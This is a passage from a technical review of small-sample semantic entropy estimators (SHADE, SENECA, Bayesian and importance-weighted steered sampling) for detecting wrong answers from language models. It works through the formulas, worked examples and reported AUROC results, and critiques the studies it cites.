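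For the running sample, the formula gives a missing mass of 0.32, compared with 0.4 from Good-Turing. Dividing the six observed classes by the coverage gives an alphabet size of 8.8. The formula also works when all ten answers differ, where it gives a missing mass of 0.58 and an alphabet size of 24.

With five answers, however, the formula gives odd results. It estimates a missing mass of 0.33 when all five answers are different, but 0.60 when the class sizes are 2, 2 and 1, even though the second sample contains more repetition. This part of SHADE then gives the same alphabet size, 7.4, for both samples.

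The other part of SHADE is a softer version of the spectral count:

$$\hat S_{soft}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\beta\lambda_i}$$

A zero eigenvalue still adds 1, and larger eigenvalues add less, with β controlling how quickly the contribution shrinks. For two completely separate blocks of five, the estimate is 2 + 8e^(−β), which is 4.9 when β is 1 and 2.4 when β is 3. The estimate therefore depends heavily on β, even when the number of groups is obvious.

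The estimated coverage determines how SHADE combines the two parts. If Ĉ is at or above a threshold τ, the combined size is

$$\hat C\cdot\frac{k}{\hat C}+(1-\hat C)\,\hat S_{soft}=k+(1-\hat C)\,\hat S_{soft}$$

This is the observed count plus a share of the soft spectral count that grows as coverage falls. Below the threshold, SHADE uses a smooth approximation to the larger of the two sizes:

$$\frac1\alpha\ln\left(e^{\alpha k/\hat C}+e^{\alpha\hat S_{soft}}\right)$$

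Finally, SHADE adds (k − 1)/(2n) to the size and computes the entropy as McCabe and colleagues do. The added term is the Miller-Madow correction, which estimates a shortfall in entropy, but SHADE uses it to adjust a number of classes. Removing the term makes little difference, changing the average AUROC from 0.694 to 0.693 with five answers.

Pan and colleagues tested the size estimates on four models and five sets of questions. They counted the classes among 100 answers and then tried to predict that number from smaller samples. The next table gives the average absolute error, in classes.

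| Estimate | 5 answers | 10 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed number of classes | 4.18 | 3.65 | 1.54 |
| Good-Turing size | 3.66 | 3.30 | 1.43 |
| Spectral count | 3.98 | 3.51 | 2.47 |
| Hybrid size of McCabe and colleagues | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.38 |
| SHADE | 2.86 | 3.01 | 1.14 |

SHADE had the smallest error at all three sample sizes, but with ten answers its error was only 0.05 classes smaller than the simpler hybrid's. SHADE's error was also slightly larger with ten answers than with five. Pan and colleagues attribute such irregularities to pooling different kinds of questions, though the other methods' errors fell steadily as the sample grew.

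The spectral count had the largest error at 50 answers, although it was among the best scores for detection in the study by McCabe and colleagues. As in their accuracy test, the reference value is too low whenever 100 answers miss some meanings.

### Better detection at five answers but not at ten

Pan and colleagues tested detection on four of the question sets, using two ways of labelling answers as wrong. The next table shows the average AUROC.

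| Score | 5 answers | 8 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE | 0.694 | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Observed number of classes | 0.677 | 0.706 | 0.701 |
| Plug-in entropy | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.705 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.654 | 0.660 | 0.671 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.616 | 0.649 |

With five answers, SHADE scored 0.694 and plug-in entropy scored 0.671. With ten, SHADE stayed at 0.694 while plug-in entropy rose to 0.705, although SHADE's estimate of the number of classes was still more accurate than the observed count. Pan and colleagues explain that detection also depends on label errors and on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

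Kernel language entropy scored below both plug-in entropy and the observed count at all three sample sizes. In the study by McCabe and colleagues, it had ranked among the top three, well above both of those scores. The two studies used different models and labels, so a good result for one of these scores may not hold in another setting.

The table also contains an inconsistency that makes SHADE's lead hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues define discrete semantic entropy as the plug-in entropy of the observed class frequencies, so the last row should match the plug-in row. Instead, it is lower by 0.032 at five answers, 0.087 at eight and 0.056 at ten. A difference in how they grouped the answers could have caused this, but they do not explain the discrepancy. SHADE's lead over plug-in entropy at five answers is 0.023, smaller than any of these gaps.

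## Solving for the missing mass

The hybrid method and SHADE both rely on the links between answers, so they work only on text. SENECA, which McCabe and Huang published in May 2026, uses only the class sizes, so it applies equally well to species counts. The name stands for "small-sample discrete entropy estimation via self-consistent missing mass". The method keeps the Chao-Shen entropy formula but replaces the Good-Turing missing mass, f₁/n, with the solution of an equation.

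Unlike Good-Turing, the equation uses the sizes of all the classes, so the estimated missing mass is never exactly 0 or 1 when the sample contains at least two classes.

### An estimate that reproduces itself

The equation starts from the formula for the expected missing mass after n answers. For a particular sample, the sum splits into a part for the classes that appeared and a part for those that did not:

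$$\mathbb{E}[M]=\sum_{\text{seen}}p_i(1-p_i)^n+\sum_{\text{unseen}}p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

The seen classes belong in the sum because the expected value is an average over all possible samples, and another sample could have missed them.

The true probabilities are unknown, but a guess m for the missing mass is enough to fill them in. If the unseen classes hold m of the probability, the seen classes hold 1 − m, so SENECA multiplies every observed fraction by 1 − m. It then assumes that there are u unseen classes and divides m equally among them. The expected missing mass becomes

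$$\mu(m)=(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\hat p_i\bigl(1-(1-m)\hat p_i\bigr)^n+m\left(1-\frac{m}{u}\right)^n$$

For most guesses m of the missing mass, the probabilities implied by m give an expected missing mass μ(m) that differs from m. SENECA chooses the value m* for which μ(m*) = m*.

This treats the missing mass of one sample as equal to the average over all samples. The two are usually close but not identical. With ten equally likely meanings and ten answers, the missing mass averages 0.35 and has a standard deviation of 0.10. McCabe and Huang checked the approximation on simulated data. When they entered the true missing mass and number of unseen classes, μ came close to the expected missing mass. When they entered only the number of unseen classes and solved for m, the errors were slightly larger.

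McCabe and Huang prove that the equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1 if u, the estimated number of unseen classes, is at least 1 and no more than a limit that grows with the number of answers. That limit is about 4.8 for five answers, 32 for ten and 100 for twenty. If u falls outside this range, SENECA replaces it with the nearest limit.

The last step is the Chao-Shen calculation with the new missing mass. Writing qᵢ for the shrunken frequency (1 − m*)p̂ᵢ, the entropy is

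$$\hat H_{SENECA}=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{q_i\ln q_i}{1-(1-q_i)^n}$$

As the sample grows, this estimate approaches the true entropy of any distribution with a finite number of classes, provided u grows more slowly than n².

### The running sample

The sampled answers to the library question fell into six classes, of sizes 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The Good-Turing estimate of the alphabet size was 10, so it is reasonable to assume that four more years went unseen.

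The iteration starts with the Good-Turing missing mass of 0.40. Putting 0.40 into μ gives 0.318, and putting in 0.318 gives 0.316. After that, the value stays the same to three decimal places. At the solution, the seen classes contribute 0.177 to the expected missing mass and the unseen classes contribute 0.139.

The frequencies 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 shrink to 0.274, 0.137 and 0.068. In the entropy formula, the class of four contributes 0.370 nats, the class of two 0.353, and each singleton 0.361. The total is 2.17 nats, almost the same as the 2.18 from Chao-Shen, even though the estimated missing mass is 0.32 instead of 0.40. If the model's true distribution is ten equally likely years, the true missing mass is exactly 0.4 and the true entropy is 2.30, so SENECA does slightly worse than Chao-Shen on this sample.

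The assumed number of unseen meanings strongly affects the missing mass but not always the entropy. The next table shows both for the running sample and for a sample in which all ten answers differ. The last row uses the upper limit for ten answers.

| Assumed unseen meanings | Running sample: missing mass | Running sample: entropy | All ten differ: missing mass | All ten differ: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
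| 1 | 0.20 | 2.16 | 0.34 | 3.63 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 2.17 | 0.45 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 2.20 | 0.59 | 3.83 |
| 32.4 | 0.73 | 2.35 | 0.79 | 4.23 |

In the running sample, the missing mass more than doubles when the assumed number of unseen meanings rises from one to ten, but the entropy rises by only 0.04 nats. A larger missing mass shrinks every frequency, which reduces each class's −q ln q. It also lowers the chance that the class appears in the sample, and dividing by that smaller chance offsets most of the reduction. The assumed number affects the entropy more when all the answers differ, because the frequencies are so small that the division more than offsets the reduction.

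The implied probability of an unseen year can be higher than that of a year in the sample. With four unseen years, each has a probability of 0.079, compared with 0.068 for a year that appeared once. With only one unseen year, its probability is 0.20, which is higher than that of the year that appeared twice. The entropy formula never uses these individual values, so they do little harm, but m* and u don't realistically describe the missing meanings.

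### Where the number of unseen classes comes from

By default, SENECA estimates the total number of classes with a regularised weighted Chebyshev estimator, which approximates the count with a polynomial and is intended for small samples. The estimator requires a minimum probability for any class. For ten answers that include at least one singleton, McCabe and Huang set this minimum to 1/35, using the same rule that gave them the limit of 35 classes, but a language model can easily produce rarer meanings.

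They also tried three other ways of estimating the number of classes, including the bias-corrected form of Chao1, and the entropy errors were about the same. This is probably because even a poor estimate of u barely changes the entropy for a sample like the one in the running example, as the table above shows. Chao1 gave slightly less bias and slightly more variance in under-sampled cases.

### Simulations with a known answer

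In the simulations quoted earlier for some of the older corrections, McCabe and Huang drew samples of ten from 72 distributions. These came from eight families, each with nine sizes ranging from 2 to 50 classes. One family has equally likely classes, three are Zipf distributions of increasing steepness, two have randomly generated probabilities, and one is a "step" in which half the classes are three times as likely as the other half. The last is a beta-binomial distribution, in which the middle classes are the most common.

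They tested eight estimators: the plug-in, Grassberger, James-Stein (the shrinkage method of Hausser and Strimmer), Chao-Shen, Chao-Wang-Jost, SENECA, Bonachela, and Valiant and Valiant. The Bonachela estimator is another formula designed for small samples. Valiant and Valiant's method first estimates the shape of the unseen part of the distribution from the sample, using linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints.

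For equally likely classes in under-sampled cases, SENECA's root-mean-squared error was 0.49 nats, compared with 1.39 for the plug-in estimate and 0.56 for Chao-Wang-Jost, the better of the two ecological corrections. An error of 1.39 nats means misjudging the effective number of meanings by a factor of four, and an error of 0.49 nats by a factor of 1.6.

For all eight families, SENECA had the lowest average error in the under-sampled cases. In well-sampled cases, where the number of classes is no larger than the sample size, it came first or second in seven of the eight. McCabe and Huang then repeated the experiment with samples of 20 and up to 100 classes. The next table gives errors in nats from both experiments, with "few" for the well-sampled cases and "many" for the under-sampled ones.

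| Estimator | Beta-binomial, n = 10: few | Many | Equally likely, n = 20: few | Many | Steep Zipf, n = 20: few | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.33 | 1.32 | 0.31 | 1.40 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Grassberger | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| James-Stein | 0.26 | 1.27 | 0.22 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Bonachela | 0.31 | 1.08 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Chao-Shen | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
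| Chao-Wang-Jost | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Valiant-Valiant | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| SENECA | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

SENECA's advantage is largest when there are many classes of similar probability, which is also when its assumption of equally likely unseen classes is most accurate. For the steep Zipf distribution with samples of 20, it is no better than Chao-Shen. With few classes, most of the corrections perform almost equally well.

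James-Stein performed best in well-sampled cases with ten samples, but not with 20. McCabe and Huang recommend considering it if the user already knows that the sample is at least as large as the number of classes. In under-sampled cases, it was often barely better than the plug-in estimate. This would be expected if it counts only the classes in the sample, because its estimate then cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of those classes. A user asking a language model an open-ended question rarely knows which case applies, so an estimator that does reasonably well in both is usually safer.

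McCabe and Huang compared the Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek estimator separately because their implementation gave no result when every answer was different, which happened in about 6% of trials. The estimator performed well on some uneven distributions with few classes but was unreliable in under-sampled cases.

### Accepting some bias to reduce the variance

SENECA has a smaller total error because it keeps both bias and variance low or moderate, though its bias is not the lowest of the eight estimators.

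Much of Chao-Shen's high variance comes from samples in which all ten answers differ in meaning. For these samples, the software McCabe and Huang used applies the workaround described earlier and returns 4.82 nats. If there are fifty equally likely meanings, the true entropy is 3.91 nats, and an exact calculation shows that such samples cause about 60% of Chao-Shen's mean squared error. SENECA's estimate for the same samples is between 3.63 and 4.23 nats, depending on u, so its error is at most about a third of Chao-Shen's.

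The missing-mass estimate showed a similar pattern when tested separately. With ten samples from equally likely classes, its error was 0.164 in under-sampled cases, compared with 0.204 for Good-Turing. In well-sampled cases, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.174 and 0.177. An estimator designed to have minimal bias had the lowest bias of those compared, but its error was higher than Good-Turing's, at 0.218 in under-sampled cases and 0.185 in well-sampled ones.

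In well-sampled cases, a simple formula by the statistician Amichai Painsky, which uses only f₁ and f₂, generally estimated the missing mass more accurately than SENECA did. In under-sampled cases with the steepest Zipf distribution, SENECA's error was 35% higher than that of the best method, which first estimates the number of classes and then converts it into a missing mass.

### Real insects

Simulated distributions have regular shapes that real data may lack. McCabe and Huang also used 58 insect collections from the ecologist Daniel Janzen's records of sweep-net catches at 25 tropical sites, made by day and night and in wet and dry conditions. The insects are all true bugs, an order that includes cicadas and aphids. Each collection contains up to 1,407 insects and 67 species. One species dominates some collections, while in others the species are nearly equally common.

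For each collection and each of five sample sizes, they ranked the eight estimators by error over 1,000 samples. Under the Borda count, an estimator earned one point for every rival it beat. SENECA finished several dozen points ahead of Chao-Shen.

That lead is small compared with the maximum possible score of 2,030 points, from 290 rankings with seven rivals in each. The Borda count also ignores the size of the differences, so an estimator earns the same point whether it beats a rival by 0.001 nats or 0.5. The result does show that SENECA also performs well on distributions that aren't artificial, but it gives little reason to expect much better estimates than Chao-Shen's on data of this kind.

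### Detecting wrong answers

McCabe and Huang also tested whether SENECA helps find a language model's wrong answers. They used five open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters: two from Microsoft's Phi family, two from IBM's Granite family, and Mistral-7B. The six datasets were HotpotQA, BioASQ, SQuAD 2.0, SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). They took up to 1,000 questions from each and left out any accompanying passages, which made the questions harder.

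The experiments followed the standard test, with ten answers per question. The largest Granite model rated each best guess from 0 to 100 for agreement with the reference, and ratings above 70 counted as correct. This model was also one of the five under test, so it graded its own answers in a fifth of the combinations. A second grading method, in which the judge answered only yes or no, led to the same conclusions.

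Each of the 30 combinations of model and dataset gave an AUROC for every score. McCabe and Huang combined these AUROCs using a random-effects meta-analysis, which gives more weight to precise results and allows the true AUROC to differ between combinations. They plotted the values but did not list them.

Five count-only alternatives to the plug-in estimate had higher combined AUROCs than both standard forms of semantic entropy, the discrete and the weighted. But the five AUROCs differed by at most about 0.00055, which means that the best alternative correctly orders at most about one more pair of wrong and right answers in 1,800 than the worst. A user who wants to detect wrong answers therefore has almost no reason to prefer one of these corrections to another. In the simulations, by contrast, the choice of correction often changed the error by tenths of a nat.

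Information from the text made more difference. SENECA-U, a variant that uses the spectral count U_EigV, had the third-highest combined AUROC, behind U_EigV alone and the hybrid entropy but ahead of kernel language entropy.

One possible reason SENECA-U did not outperform the hybrid entropy is how it handles samples with a single meaning class. When all ten answers fall into one class, the solution of SENECA's equation is zero for any permitted number of unseen classes, and the entropy is also zero. If U_EigV affects only the number of unseen classes, SENECA-U cannot rank these questions, whereas the hybrid entropy can.

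## Bayesian estimates and adaptive sampling

If five sampled answers all have the same meaning, the plug-in entropy is zero, and most of the corrections described so far leave it at zero, even though the model may well produce other meanings if sampled again. A Bayesian estimate averages the entropy over all the distributions that could have produced the sample, so it stays above zero even when the answers agree. The average depends on the prior, which is how plausible each distribution is assumed to be before sampling, and with only five answers the prior can affect the estimate more than the answers do.

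### A prior over the meaning probabilities

The assumption takes the form of a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of p₁ to p_K. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution:

$$\pi(p_1,\dots,p_K)\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{K}p_i^{\,\alpha-1}$$

Here K is the number of possible meanings and α is the prior weight. When α is 1, every set of probabilities is equally plausible. A smaller α favours distributions in which a few meanings dominate, and a larger one favours even distributions.

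After n answers, the updated distribution, or posterior, is also a Dirichlet distribution, with α + n_i in place of α for meaning i. The prior therefore acts like α imaginary answers for each meaning. Writing a_i for α + n_i and A for the sum of all the a_i, the average entropy over the posterior is

$$\mathbb{E}[H\mid \text{data}]=\psi(A+1)-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{a_i}{A}\,\psi(a_i+1)$$

where ψ is the digamma function used earlier.

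Suppose the model answers the library question five times and always says 1911, and suppose there are five possible years and α is 1. Then a_i is 6 for 1911 and 1 for each of the other years, and A is 10. Euler's constant cancels, which leaves

$$2.929-0.6\times 2.45-0.4\times 1 = 1.06 \text{ nats}$$

With no answers, the same formula gives 1.28 nats. Five unanimous answers lower the estimate by only 0.22, because there are as many imaginary answers as real ones. Ten unanimous answers would lower it to 0.84, twenty to 0.59 and a hundred to 0.20.

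The prior weight matters just as much. With α = 0.1, the estimate for five identical answers is 0.23 instead of 1.06. The assumed number of meanings can matter even more, as the next table shows for α = 1.

| Possible meanings | No answers | Five identical answers | Running sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 1.74 | 1.95 |
| 20 | 2.60 | 2.47 | 2.56 |
| 50 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.46 |

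With fifty possible meanings, the estimate is almost the same whether the model has given five answers with the same meaning, ten answers that name six different years, or no answers at all.

### Mixing priors to leave the entropy open

A Dirichlet prior with α = 1 favours no set of probabilities over any other, but it concentrates the entropy in a narrow range. For a thousand possible meanings, the entropy could be anything from 0 to 6.91 nats, yet under this prior it has a mean of 6.49 and a standard deviation of only 0.02. Smaller values of α lower the mean and widen the range, but the range is still narrow. With α = 0.01, for example, the mean is 2.91 and the standard deviation is 0.23.

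Ilya Nemenman, Fariel Shafee and William Bialek noticed this problem and solved it by mixing Dirichlet priors with different weights. For a given α, the average entropy before any data is

$$\xi(\alpha)=\psi(K\alpha+1)-\psi(\alpha+1)$$

which rises from 0 to ln K as α grows. They gave each α a share of the mixture proportional to the slope of this curve, dξ/dα. The average entropies of the priors are then spread evenly between 0 and ln K, so the mixture favours no particular level.

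The sampled answers make some values of α more plausible than others. With five possible meanings, the chance that five answers all agree is 50% under a prior with α = 0.1, but only 4% with α = 1. Five identical answers therefore shift the mixture strongly toward small α. The entropy estimate, computed numerically, falls from 0.80 nats before any answers to about 0.22. With α fixed at 1, the same five answers lowered the estimate only from 1.28 to 1.06.

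Most of this information comes from repeated meanings. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so if a model has M equally likely meanings, about 45/M pairs will agree on average. A few repeats among ten answers therefore suggest that the model has at most a few dozen common meanings, even if most of them never appeared. The same reasoning explains the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely among 365 days. The estimator can thus work with far fewer samples than meanings when the distribution is reasonably regular.

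If all ten answers differ, a larger α always fits the data better, and the sample sets no upper limit on the entropy. The estimate then depends on the prior and on the user's value for K. The implementation that McCabe and Huang tested returned no result in this case.

### A learned prior and a bound from token probabilities

Ciosek and colleagues developed a Bayesian estimator for semantic entropy that needs no fixed value for K. They learn from data how many meanings questions usually have, and they use sequence probabilities to rule out distributions that the class sizes alone would allow.

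They first drew 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions for every model and dataset, and used the first 200 questions to estimate a prior P(K) on the number of meanings. For a new question, the estimator updates this prior with the sampled answers and averages over the possible values of K:

$$\mathbb{E}[H\mid \text{data}]=\sum_{K}P(K\mid \text{data})\;\mathbb{E}[H\mid K,\text{data}]$$

The prior weight α is 0.5. Changing it to 0.1 or 1 made little difference to detection in tests with Llama 2 on TriviaQA. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so α can change the entropies a great deal without affecting AUROC.

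The token probabilities give a lower bound on the probability of each meaning. If the model assigns probability 0.6 to "1911" and 0.1 to "It opened in 1911", then the meaning must have a probability of at least 0.7, because wordings not yet seen can only add to it. In general,

$$p_i\;\ge\; b_i=\sum_{s\in C_i}p(s)$$

where the sum runs over the different wordings in class C_i. The estimator discards every distribution that violates one of these bounds. The closed formula no longer applies to what remains, so the program draws random points from the allowed region, weights each by its Dirichlet density, and averages their entropies.

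In the example with five identical answers, five possible years and α = 1, a lower bound of 0.9 on the probability of 1911 reduces the estimate from 1.06 to about 0.36 nats. A lower bound of 0.1 leaves it at 1.06, because five identical answers already make a probability below 0.1 very unlikely. Weighted semantic entropy is zero in both cases because of its rescaling.

### Sampling until the estimate settles

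A posterior also has a variance, which measures how uncertain the entropy still is. Ciosek and colleagues keep drawing answers to a question while this variance is above a threshold, so the number of answers varies between questions, and the threshold determines the average.

The variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[H\mid \text{data}]=\mathbb{E}_K\big[\mathrm{Var}[H\mid K,\text{data}]\big]+\mathrm{Var}_K\big[\mathbb{E}[H\mid K,\text{data}]\big]$$

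One comes from not knowing the probabilities for a given K, and the other from not knowing K.

With a fixed K and no token probabilities, this rule can take more samples when the model's answers agree than when they differ, which is the opposite of what a user would want. For five possible meanings and α = 1, the posterior standard deviation of the entropy is 0.24 nats after five identical answers and 0.11 after five different ones, so the program would keep sampling in the first case and stop in the second. Five identical answers even raise the standard deviation from its initial value of 0.18, because they conflict with a prior that favors more varied answers.

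The bounds and the prior on K correct this. If the repeated answer has a sequence probability of at least 0.9, the standard deviation falls from 0.24 to about 0.06, and sampling can stop early. If five answers all differ, however, the number of possible meanings remains uncertain. The estimated entropy would be 1.43 nats with five possible meanings and 1.98 with ten, and this difference adds to the variance.

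### Detection with two and five answers

Ciosek and colleagues tested the estimator on Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, using TriviaQA, SQuAD, SVAMP and Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google). They used the 800 questions per dataset that had not gone into the prior, and graded answers by word overlap with the reference. Generating the answers took more than a week on one A100 GPU, while estimating the entropies took about 12 minutes on a CPU.

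They also fixed two bugs in the original semantic entropy code. One occasionally put identical answers in different classes. The other omitted the probability of the token that ends an answer, so the sequence probabilities sometimes added up to more than one. The second bug would have been serious here because no distribution can satisfy lower bounds that add up to more than one.

The next table gives AUROCs for a fixed number of answers per question. The averages are over all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

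| Estimate | 1 answer | 2 answers | 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, Llama 2 on SVAMP | 0.796 | 0.855 | 0.871 |
| Plug-in, Llama 2 on SVAMP | 0.500 | 0.748 | 0.849 |
| Bayesian, average | 0.703 | 0.749 | 0.781 |
| Plug-in, average | 0.500 | 0.677 | 0.765 |

The Bayesian estimate leads by an average of 0.07 with two answers and by less than 0.02 with five. With nine answers, the plug-in estimate is ahead for Mistral on TriviaQA, 0.704 to 0.698.

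The published confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty in these comparisons. They include only the variation from resampling answers, so baselines that don't use the sampled answers have an error of exactly zero, even though their AUROCs would change with a different set of questions. For Llama 2 on SVAMP, the Bayesian estimate scores 0.899 with four answers and 0.871 with five, a drop larger than the two intervals account for. The lead of 0.107 with two answers on that dataset is still convincing, but the lead of 0.022 with five is not.

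Ciosek and colleagues report that, when the number of answers can vary, the method needs 53% as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC. An earlier version of the paper gave 59%.

### Where the advantage comes from

The comparison favours the Bayesian estimator because it uses data that the other methods lack. Learning its prior on K takes 100 answers to each of 200 questions, or 20,000 answers for every model and dataset. If the alternative is ten answers per question, a 47% saving is 4.7 answers per question, so a user would need about 4,300 questions to save as many answers as the prior required. The 200 questions are easy to collect because they need no reference answers, but they came from the same dataset as the test questions, and a deployed system may receive a much less uniform mix.

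The one-answer results help separate the effect of the prior from that of the token probabilities. With a single answer, every question has one class of size one, and the prior is the same for every question in a dataset, so only the sequence probability can rank one question above another. It gives an average AUROC of 0.703, higher than the plug-in estimate reaches with two answers. Much of the advantage at small budgets therefore seems to come from token probabilities, which the plug-in estimate does not use. Weighted semantic entropy loses this information by rescaling the probabilities, and two versions of it averaged only 0.70 and 0.68 with two answers.

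A simpler score sometimes works better with the same information. For Mistral, a baseline based on the likelihood of an answer outperformed the one-answer Bayesian estimate on three of the four datasets. On SQuAD, for example, the baseline scored 0.698, compared with 0.628 for the Bayesian estimate.

Adaptive sampling did not affect the AUROCs in the table, because every question received the same number of answers, but it could explain part of the 53% figure. None of these results shows how well the estimator would work with the bounds but without the learned prior, the version that would be easiest to adopt.

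### Exploring alternatives to important words

Ordinary sampling often produces answers with the same meaning, so another way to reduce the number of answers needed is to make each new one more likely to differ in meaning. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, combined this idea with a Bayesian estimator that has the same Dirichlet prior, lower bounds and stopping rule as the one above but needs no training questions to learn P(K).

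Instead, the prior on K is a Poisson distribution whose mean comes from the first answer. The program removes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning changes, which gives the token an importance weight w_j. The mean is the perplexity of the answer, weighted by importance:

$$\lambda=\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_j w_j \ln p(t_j\mid t_{<j})}{\sum_j w_j}\right)$$

where p(t_j | t_{<j}) is the probability of token t_j given the tokens before it. If "1911" has nearly all the importance in an answer and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, λ is about 4, and the prior expects about four meanings.

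To explore further, the program picks an earlier answer and replaces an important token with one of the three most likely alternatives. For example, it might replace 1911 with 1908 after "The library opened in". The model then continues from the new token as usual.

These answers no longer follow the model's distribution, so counting each one as 1 would overstate the probability of rare meanings. Importance weighting corrects this by weighting each answer by p/q, where p is its probability under the model and q is its probability under the altered procedure. The two procedures differ only at the replaced token, which the program inserts with certainty, so p/q equals the model's probability of choosing that token. If the model would have chosen 1908 with probability 0.2, the answer adds 0.2 instead of 1 to the count for its meaning.

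With two possible meanings and α = 1, an ordinary answer of 1911 and a steered answer of 1908 give Dirichlet parameters of 2 and 1.2. The method then scales these up to 2.5 and 1.5, so that they sum to the number of answers drawn plus the prior weights. Ordinary counting would give 2 and 2.

Sun and colleagues describe the weighted estimate as unbiased under certain assumptions about how the tokens are selected. But weights can only correct the probabilities of answers that the altered procedure can produce. If every replacement removes 1911, that year can appear only in the ordinary answers, and the result depends on how the method combines those with the altered ones.

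Sun and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B on CoQA, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA. It had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons. With two answers per question, it averaged 0.800, the same as ordinary semantic entropy with five, which fits their claim that it needs about half as many samples. The 12.6% average improvement they report with two answers is a relative gain over the strongest baseline, SDLG, an earlier method that also replaces tokens. AUROC rose from 0.710 to 0.800 with two answers and from 0.810 to 0.861 with five.

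The evaluation labelled a question as a hallucination if any of three sampled answers was wrong, which may have helped all the methods that measure disagreement. If each answer had an 80% chance of being right, the question would still be labelled a hallucination almost half the time, so the label partly measures how much the answers vary. For Llama 2 on SimpleQA, 98.5% of the questions were labelled hallucinations, so the AUROC of 0.959 depends on very few correct cases. The comparison also leaves out the closest alternative, the estimator of Ciosek and colleagues.

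Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, though only for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA.

| Version | 2 answers | 5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.855 | 0.913 |
| Without guided exploration | 0.823 | 0.892 |
| K assumed to be one more than the number observed | 0.812 | 0.878 |
| Bayesian estimate, same number of answers for every question | 0.798 | 0.885 |
| Ordinary semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.866 |

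With two answers, the Bayesian estimate scores 0.039 higher than ordinary semantic entropy, and letting the number of answers vary adds another 0.057, the largest gain from any single part tested. Every version uses token probabilities, which affect the prior, the bounds and the importance weights, so their separate contribution is unclear. The one-answer results above suggest that it could be large.

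### Steering away from earlier answers

Replacing tokens does not guarantee a new meaning, because the new answer may repeat something the model has already said. Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, compare each new answer with all the earlier ones while the model is still writing it. They change the probability of each possible next token y_t to

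$$\ln \tilde q(y_t\mid y_{<t})=\ln p(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\lambda\max_{s\in S}E(y_{\le t},s)$$

and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Here S is the set of earlier answers, λ is the strength of the penalty, and E is the average probability that the partial answer and the earlier answer entail each other. A token that leads toward an earlier answer becomes less likely.

Entailment models normally expect complete sentences, so Park and Cho trained about 0.3% of their model's parameters on text cut off at random points and marked as unfinished. Their method also adjusts the penalty strength λ during sampling, because a weak penalty allows repetition and a strong one can make the answers incoherent. A variant works with masked diffusion models, which fill in an answer in stages instead of writing from left to right.

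If a model answers 1911 with probability 0.8 and 1908 with probability 0.2, its entropy is 0.50 nats. If the first answer is 1911, λ is 2, and E is 1 for the same year and 0 for the other, the penalty multiplies the probability of 1911 by e^(−2). After rescaling, 1911 has probability 0.35 and 1908 has probability 0.65.

If the second answer is 1908, its importance weight is 0.2/0.65, or 0.31, while the first answer has a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by their total gives shares of 0.76 and 0.24 for the two years, and an entropy of 0.55 nats. Weighting the answers equally would give 0.69. Over all possible pairs of answers, the average estimate is 0.42 nats with steering and 0.22 with ordinary sampling. Steering removes most of the shortfall in this case because the second answer usually has the other meaning.

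It does not remove the bias completely, since the weights of the observed answers always add up to one and unseen meanings still get no weight. The weights can also be very uneven. One measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be about as informative. Park and Cho report that it stayed above 40% of the number drawn, so 16 steered answers had an effective sample size of at least 6.4.

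They add a control variate, a correction that uses the answers' log probabilities to reduce the variance of the estimate. The formula in the main text centres these log probabilities on their weighted average, then subtracts a multiple of the weighted average of the centred values. That second average is always zero, so the correction as printed has no effect.

With 16 answers per question, steering gave a higher AUROC than ordinary sampling in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.08 on average. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77 on CoQA and from 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.88 to 0.89 on TruthfulQA. Steering was best or tied for best in 12 combinations, and another sampling method was ahead by 0.01 in the other three. Most reported standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.06, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.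 All the sampling methods used the same entropy calculation, so this comparison isolates the effect of sampling better than the one by Sun and colleagues.

The earlier corrections do not directly apply to a steered sample, because Good-Turing, Chao-Shen and SENECA all assume that the answers are independent draws from the model's own distribution. Steering creates extra singletons by design, so these methods would overestimate the missing mass.

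Steering also takes more computation than ordinary sampling for the same number of answers, because it has to score each candidate token against every earlier answer. With ten candidates per step and answers of five tokens, 16 answers would require 12,000 entailment judgements, compared with at most 240 to group the finished answers. The model also has to write steered answers one after another, while it can generate ordinary samples in parallel. The results therefore show a gain for a given number of answers, but not for a given amount of time or computation.

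## Unseen wordings and unseen meanings

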